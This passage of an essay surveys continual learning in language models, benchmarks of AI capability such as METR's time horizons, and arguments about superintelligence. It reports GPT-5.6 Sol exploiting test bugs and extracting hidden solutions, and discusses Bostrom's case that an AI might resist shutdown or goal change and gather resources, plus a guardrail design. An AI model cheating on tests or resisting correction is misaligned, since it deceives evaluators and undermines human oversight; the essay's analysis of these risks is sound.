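In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to that. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats. Another used 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked about it, drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with common knowledge.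 The researchers then asked the model new questions about the first nineteen facts. Some required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid.

The model answered 1 per cent of these questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46 per cent after training on varied examples. A further experiment found that how well the model retained an old fact depended on how the researchers taught it later ones. When they taught it ten later facts through varied examples, it still answered over 40 per cent of the questions about the original fact correctly, however it had learned that fact, but when they taught the later facts by repetition, it answered less than 10 per cent.

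A model often kept a trace of a fact it could no longer use. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact. Training had made the sentence stating that fact more probable, and in the median case 69 per cent of that increase remained. Forgetting in these models was partly a failure to use something still present, as when a person can't recall a name but recognises it on hearing it.

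*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares changing the weights with changing only the text around them. It puts a model with 8 billion weights through sequences of tasks using eight methods. None of them worked well everywhere:

- One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. It improved performance on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, and then lost nearly all of the gain when the task changed to biology.
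- Another method trained the weights while pulling the new version towards the outputs of the previous one. It kept all three skills in that sequence at or above their starting level. When facts on Wikipedia had changed, however, it struggled to learn the new ones and also damaged facts that had not changed.
- Reinforcement learning dealt best with changed facts, but got worse when it had to predict share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.

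So a system can also forget without any change in its weights, if new instructions displace old ones. These comparisons used only one small model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and much more capable models may manage their notes better. But larger models may not forget less when their weights are updated. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes training models on feedback from their deployment, cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

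### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and is one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks language models have a more basic problem than their fixed weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, he called having a goal a central part of the mind. Animals learn by acting and finding out what happens. A squirrel that wants to reach a bird feeder tries one route after another until it succeeds, and nobody gives it examples of the correct muscle movements.

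In pre-training, a language model gets only examples, which show what a writer put next but not whether writing it achieved anything. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton concluded that such a model has nothing to learn from, because it has no goal in the world and so nothing that happens after it produces a sentence can count as a success or a failure for it. On this view, letting the weights change after training would not help, because there would be no signal for how to change them.

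This is a fair description of pre-training, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. If a developer rewards Codex for making tests pass, there is a goal, and a result such as "expected 50, got 55" is feedback from a program that really ran. Codex gets the same kind of feedback when it works for a customer, but nobody uses it to change the weights on the spot. Sutton's argument is stronger for ordinary conversations, where a user who got bad advice may leave without saying so.

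Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn throughout their lives. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent learns in advance will therefore be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. This is also why they reject training models on ever more artificial data, which would require people to decide what good data looks like. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Somebody would have to understand the problem before they could generate the data, but a drone could learn from its own flights without anyone understanding the problem first.

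Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes to training. Each weight would have its own step size, which the system would also learn, so that most weights would hardly move when a new example arrives. The system would also keep adding new units at random, as in continual backpropagation.

The two-weight model shows how these changes could work together. Suppose it has learned to output 2 for (1, 1), and then gains a new unit that outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). If the old weights have tiny step sizes, training the model to output 3 for (1, 0) raises the new unit's weight to almost 2 and leaves the old weights nearly unchanged, so the output for (1, 1) stays close to 2. If all the step sizes were equal, w₁ and the new weight would each rise by 1, and the output for (1, 1) would rise to 3. It is hard to get a unit that responds to one input and not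 the other, since random units will mostly be useless.

No published result shows that this works for a large language model. When Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise more and more kinds of object, they kept training it on the old kinds too, because they were testing whether it could still learn new things, not whether it forgot old ones. Javed says that Oak Lab could not convert an existing model but would have to train one from scratch, and that a new approach would perform worse before it performed better. He and Sutton are building a company on the idea, and Sequoia is a venture capital firm, so there is reason to treat their confidence with some caution.

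Sutton also said in the interview that the field has essentially no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. GPT-6 Astra looks like a counterexample, because it modelled the patrols in the ARC-AGI-3 maze. But the game was small and predictable, and Sutton could answer that the model didn't last, because Astra built it in its context and in code.

### Learning on the job

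Patel's own argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), is that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small task in their jobs. He describes a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because another laboratory that prepares its slides differently would need its own training run, as would the next small task in the same laboratory. A new colleague would pick all of this up from a few comments. Patel thinks most jobs consist of such tasks.

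He also sees evidence in AI companies' spending on a great many artificial environments where models practise using browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that if they aren't, AGI isn't close. He accepts that teaching a common skill such as browser use once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, but he doesn't think this applies to skills specific to a company. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

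One reply is that a model could learn from information in its context without changing its weights. Patel makes this case himself in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often need six months to become useful, but a model that could hold those six months in its context might not need to change its weights. The experiment with invented facts gives this some support. When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, the unmodified model answered 91 per cent of questions about it acceptably, compared with 4 per cent without it. The marking was more lenient than for the 46 per cent result, but putting the fact in the prompt was clearly a more reliable way of teaching it than training.

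Notes can also preserve a skill. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests agents on chains of dependent tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A model with 32 billion weights completed 32.4 per cent of three-step chains. With a playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts, and no change to its weights, it completed 46.5 per cent. The gains shrank on longer chains, and success was close to zero at ten steps.

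*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that context may let a model recombine concepts it already has, but that new concepts would require new weights. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. A page of instructions seems unlikely to replace those years. In the macrophage example, a model may learn the difference from context if the biologist can describe it or show it in a few pictures, but perhaps not if a person needs months of training to see it.

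In another reply, a reader answering Patel argued that even if a model needs a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies can collect it at once, and the company can train the next version on what they found. The model behind a product would then learn new jobs faster than people do, although each version stays fixed. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

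Patel's later essay extends that exception to much more ordinary work. Software developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to practise on, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. He thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using websites than at programming. Javed objects instead that joint retraining serves the average customer. Someone who wants to teach a model a private way of working does not want to compete with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

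### Deployed systems

As of December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, according to Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likewise described the weights of leading models as frozen once companies deploy them. Sutton was still complaining about this later in 2026.

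Narrower products learn from use. Cursor, which makes programming software, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company updates it several times a day. Javed counts this model and Cursor's larger one, Composer, as examples of continual learning. As he understands it, though, the company gathers data from many users and then makes one update for everybody. Updating on a single user's example would damage what the model already knows. This rapid retraining makes "slow to change" a poor description of the product, even though the model does not learn during a conversation.

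Researchers at Google have built models that go on learning after training. Their Titans design adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model processes input, and change more when the input is surprising. In its successor, Hope, different parts of the network change at different speeds. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages from their input, first Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model lost its Manchu as it learned Kalamang, while a version whose parts changed at different speeds kept almost all of it. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such a model probably just forgets a little less, and that it still depends on people to prepare its data.

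Even if the technical problems were solved, companies would still have reasons to keep the weights fixed. They keep the service affordable by processing many users' requests together, which they could no longer do if every user had a different version of the weights. Changing the weights could also make a model less safe, because its habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a programming assistant that learns from its users. Many users object when it refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it, and the results of the tests it passed before release no longer describe how it behaves.

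## How far capabilities have changed

A developer can leave one model's weights unchanged and still release a better model a few months later, so the claim that the whole field has barely progressed needs separate evidence. David Deutsch made that claim bluntly in his 2012 essay, where he denied that the quest for AGI had made any progress.

### What Deutsch means by progress

Deutsch thought AGI was possible. He argued that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, so some program must be able to think as people do. But he thought we lacked an account of how people create new explanations. In his view, nobody can write the program until someone solves that philosophical problem, and building better translation or chess programs doesn't help solve it.

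He has not softened his position since. In a later talk, he claimed that AGIs are people, that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI, and that there is no sign of AGI being imminent, according to a summary published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More recently, according to The Decoder, he argued that nobody can test for AGI the way they would test software.

His complaint is therefore about the field's direction, and "slow" is a misleading word for it. The claim that AI systems can do little more today than they could a few years ago is a different one, and it can be tested with measurements.

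### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which one can write as

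P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time people need, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures imply a b of about 0.58, and a success rate of about 71 per cent on a one-hour task. Extended to 99 per cent success, the same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That last figure is unreliable because a few broken tasks would be enough to produce it, which is partly why METR declines to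 publish 99 per cent horizons. Still, a model with a horizon of several hours can fail frequently on short jobs.

A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be far from it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

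METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January and has added others since. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives much of the series in round figures:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
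| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 (METR's result) | At least 16 hours |

The later figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more. METR warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusted none of these values.

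This uncertainty has a limited effect on the trend. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours. Both are shorter than the seven months that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found for the period since 2019.

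A small difference in doubling time soon becomes a large difference in growth. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in one year and 35 in three. Doubling every four months multiplies it by 8 in one year and 512 in three.

In November 2026, METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, conclude that progress is fast but increasingly difficult to measure. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

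These figures come mainly from software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to examine other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

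### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. This avoids a common problem, that a benchmark becomes useless for comparison once every new model gets nearly full marks. The method assigns a capability C to each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a to each benchmark, and chooses them so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

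fits all the known scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, so the best score rose only about 4 points in the 15 months to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then rose 20 points in the 14 months to GPT-5, and another 12 in the 10 months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

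Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent around April 2024. It connects this with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a slightly higher rate for OpenAI's own version of the index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

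Progress is a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve in METR's data because the two measure the same progress in different units. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of fast forecasts, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each five-point rise on the index has gone with about one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

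Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no scale for AI capability on which each step always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. If he is right, critics can't claim that progress has been small in some absolute sense either. But we could still rank models by capability and identify tasks that a system can do now and no system could do before.

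### FrontierMath

Mathematics supplies a clear example of such a fact. Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level problems with answers that software can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

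These two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the Tier 4 set with a corrected version containing 43 problems. Some early models may have lost marks for correct answers, but that could explain only part of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the whole collection, and the best early model had really solved all the faulty ones, its true score would still have been below 50 per cent.

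Flawed benchmarks are a reason to distrust exact figures, and Sol's cheating is a reason to distrust a high score until someone has checked how the model got it. Neither problem makes it likely that models haven't improved. Several measures with different flaws have risen together, and so have scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new to the models.

### Benchmarks and real work

A better argument for modest change is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. As Lee points out, a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people, its goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The people in its experiments also had no prior knowledge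 of the project, so a "two-hour task" would take a new employee two hours, and perhaps an experienced one far less.

According to Naam, data from inside AI companies suggest that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests. Benchmark trends would have predicted success at the same rate on tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

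The same data also show rapid improvement. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed by themselves doubled between March and October, and the share of longer ones rose even faster. The last two rows of this table are not OpenAI's. They come from drawing METR's curve through its two success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups:

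| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points always fit such a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie far from the tasks OpenAI measured, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests how both sides can be right. On this estimate, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, which is Naam's complaint. Agents became much more likely to finish a long job without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

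OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder ones, these figures understate the progress. Success also varied widely by the kind of work, from 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Models are weakest where nobody can quickly check the result. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits with how developers train them. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a grader is much easier to build for code or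 mathematics than for a choice of research direction.

Even on a task with a clear score, agents had trouble improving on good human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to cut it further. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimates that people spent roughly $2,500 on each 1 per cent improvement. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. This experiment too shows improvement from older to newer models, though from a very low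 starting point.

### Old methods on a larger scale

Critics have a stronger case when they say the methods have changed little. Today's leading language models are still mostly transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers still train them by gradient descent, which is much older. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CMSWire there is plenty of room to improve systems with techniques "we already know about". He also thinks AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs.

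*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested how much better the methods had become. An earlier estimate was that improved algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed. Together, those innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. The researchers estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations added less than another factor of 10.

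Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks previously used for language, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, from modest in small models to very large in the biggest ones. With this effect included, they could account for a factor of nearly 7,000, most of it from the switch to transformers. This suggests that much of what looks like a decade of steady invention came from the transformer and a large increase in hardware.

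That study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI still estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year, although this estimate may also depend on the scale at which it is made. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning has changed how developers train language models, and Epoch's index began to rise faster at about the same time. But this was a new use of reinforcement learning, a method that is decades old.

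Continuity of method matters to arguments that this whole family of systems can't acquire some ability. If fixed weights or missing causal models are built into the usual design, a larger version may share the defect. But continuity of method gives no reason to think that the abilities these systems can acquire have changed little. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra share much of their design, yet their results on METR's tasks differ by a factor of several hundred.

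### The pace inside Anthropic

If AI were transforming research, its developers should be among the first to benefit. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. People have cited this as evidence that even the developers see no dramatic change. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

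METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth over the past year was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

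There are several reasons not to treat the doubling as established:

- Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis.
- METR acknowledges, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.
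- Naam attributes much of the rise to Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of it.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. METR does not base this on staff's estimates of their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered their answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

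Anthropic's August statement is therefore out of date as evidence that little has changed, although one fast year does not amount to a sustained doubling. People also still do the most important work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's researchers similarly credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

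### Why the economy changes more slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for gradual change. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and argue that different things limit the speed of each. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. They expect adoption of AI to be even slower where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine.

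Whether machine learning is slow to change depends on the kind of change. The basic methods have changed little since 2017. Since 2023, systems have improved enormously at well-specified tasks and substantially, from a lower level, at messy work. Effects on the wider economy have so far been much smaller.

Adoption figures support the last of these. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok report that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same question in a US Census survey. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

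Slow adoption is weak evidence of what a model can do, since a company may hold back for other reasons. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a commentary on the Mythos result, argues that a new record will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their caution is reasonable, because the 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent one. A manager who has to check every result may save little time even if most are correct.

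AI can also increase output without a matching increase in value. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

Adoption can be quick where users understand the tools and can judge the results themselves. At OpenAI, daily agent use per researcher rose from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 such days, and by October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. The company's research staff gave a median answer of 40 per cent of their team's headcount when asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months.

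## What the claims imply for superintelligence

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still could not complete by themselves more than half of the research tasks that take a person between two and eight hours. Superintelligence would be far beyond that. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the term widely known, defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. A sceptic might use the charge about agency to argue that machine learning will never get that far:

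1. Superintelligence needs agency.
2. Machine learning systems have no agency.
3. Therefore machine learning will not produce superintelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second line is about systems that exist now and the third is about systems that may exist later. For it to follow, the sceptic has to claim that machine learning *cannot* produce agency, and mean the same thing by "agency" in both premises.

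If she means thin agency, superintelligence plausibly needs it, at least to run a laboratory or a company, which involves choosing steps because of where they lead. But GPT-6 Astra has worked out the unstated goals of unfamiliar games and reached them in fewer moves than most people, so it is hard to maintain that machine learning cannot produce thin agency.

If she means thick agency, her claim about machine learning is much easier to defend, since no present system has clearly set a goal of its own and kept to it when assigned a conflicting task. Her weak premise is then that superintelligence needs agency. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns performance and mentions neither kind of agency. A system that designed better drugs and wrote better laws than any person would count towards meeting it, no matter who had asked for them.

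Deutsch would disagree, because he thinks general intelligence consists of choosing one's own problems. One could also argue that choosing good problems is itself a cognitive domain, and that models are weak at it, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations. But a person can be excellent at choosing problems without having chosen the purpose they serve. A committee at a cancer charity may have an excellent record of picking research projects, even though the charity's founders decided that it would fund cancer research. A machine with the same talent would still find treatments even if Deutsch didn't consider it a general intelligence.

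### Why many goals favour acquiring resources

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could be dangerous does not depend on thick agency either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, programmers could give a superintelligence the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom even allows for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi's view that language models have no beliefs or desires would therefore not be enough to rule out the kind of machine Bostrom worries about.

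Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate more if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it becomes more intelligent, has better technology and controls more computers. The same conditions would help a machine whose goal was to count grains of sand. Bostrom concludes that the pi machine might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, and act against them once it expected to produce more without them.

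A modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It might have miscounted, so it has a reason to check. If the chance of a miscount is 1 per cent and each check halves it, the first check raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. The gains never reach zero, so an agent that cares about nothing else always has a reason to check again and to acquire more equipment for checking. But if the agent treated each check as being as bad as a 0.1-point drop in its chance of success, it would stop after three.

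Bostrom adds that an agent may not find resources worth gathering if it has no easy way to get them, and that an agent with powerful rivals may find they have already taken everything. He admits that nobody fully understands these strategic considerations.

The thesis also weakens any reassurance people might take from the enactive account of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model has nothing at stake because it does not maintain itself. Bostrom's machine need not value its own survival either. It would protect itself because it could not calculate pi if someone dismantled it, as a courier looks after a van she doesn't care about. Bostrom also expects that software that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. So the agents that gave up their own runs during the Hugging Face incident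 are not evidence against his thesis.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires had been picked at random. Gallow found that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards choices that give it more options later and, as Bostrom expected, towards keeping its present desires. But Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

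Whether this refutes Bostrom depends on how one models a resource. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can pick from three. If the agent ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. Money and computing power seem to work like the second door, because their owner can turn them into many other things. If "having more computers" is instead one of two final outcomes, a random ranking puts it first half the time. Bostrom's thesis is about getting into a better position for later, so the first model fits it better. In any case, developers reward success at long projects rather than picking goals at random, and money and computers help with most of those projects.

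A critic can therefore accept all of Bostrom's claims about resources and still deny that the machine has goals of its own. Fernandez Macias holds a similar position.

### Intelligence without agency

If thin agency makes a superintelligence dangerous, engineers might try to build one without it. Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, described one way in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains the idea with a future version of Google Translate that translates better than any human but has no wish to do anything else, not even to get better at translating. Other services would invent machines, write books or plan election campaigns. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Drexler expected them to separate mental abilities in the same way.

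These services would not improve themselves. Some might solve problems in AI research, but people would still decide how to use the solutions. Drexler accepted that somebody would eventually build a self-improving agent and that this could go very badly. He hoped that by then superintelligent services would be able to detect the agent and help people contain it. In the meantime, he worried more about people misusing the services.

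The prediction that abilities would stay in separate products has held up poorly. In 2019, as the review noted, Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were different systems, and nobody had a reason to combine them. Today a single language model translates, writes software and solves mathematical problems. The idea of limited services has held up better. Codex is a service in one sense, because it works on the task it is given and hands control back when it finishes, although it plans and corrects itself along the way. The safety of such a system would depend on limiting the length and scope of its goals, not on an absence of thin agency.

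The reviewer doubted that agency and thought can be fully separated. Even perception involves choosing where to look, and someone studying a hard problem has to choose which books to read and which part to tackle first. A system that makes such choices well might outperform one that cannot make them. Drexler replied that a service could have broad knowledge and learn as it goes without being an agent.

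In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), LawZero founder Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another kind of separation. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer was. If health records could be explained either by a vitamin working or by careful people being more likely to take it, the system should report that both explanations remain possible. They also want to use it as a guardrail. Before an agent such as Codex acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would do harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

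This proposal partly answers the reviewer's doubt. The question of which experiment would best distinguish two theories has a correct answer, and a system can give it without wanting the experiment to happen. People would then decide whether to run it. But a short program could turn the same system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the step that would most increase a company's profits and carrying out each answer. A harness already does something similar with a language model. Whoever built a Scientist AI would therefore have to control how other people used it.

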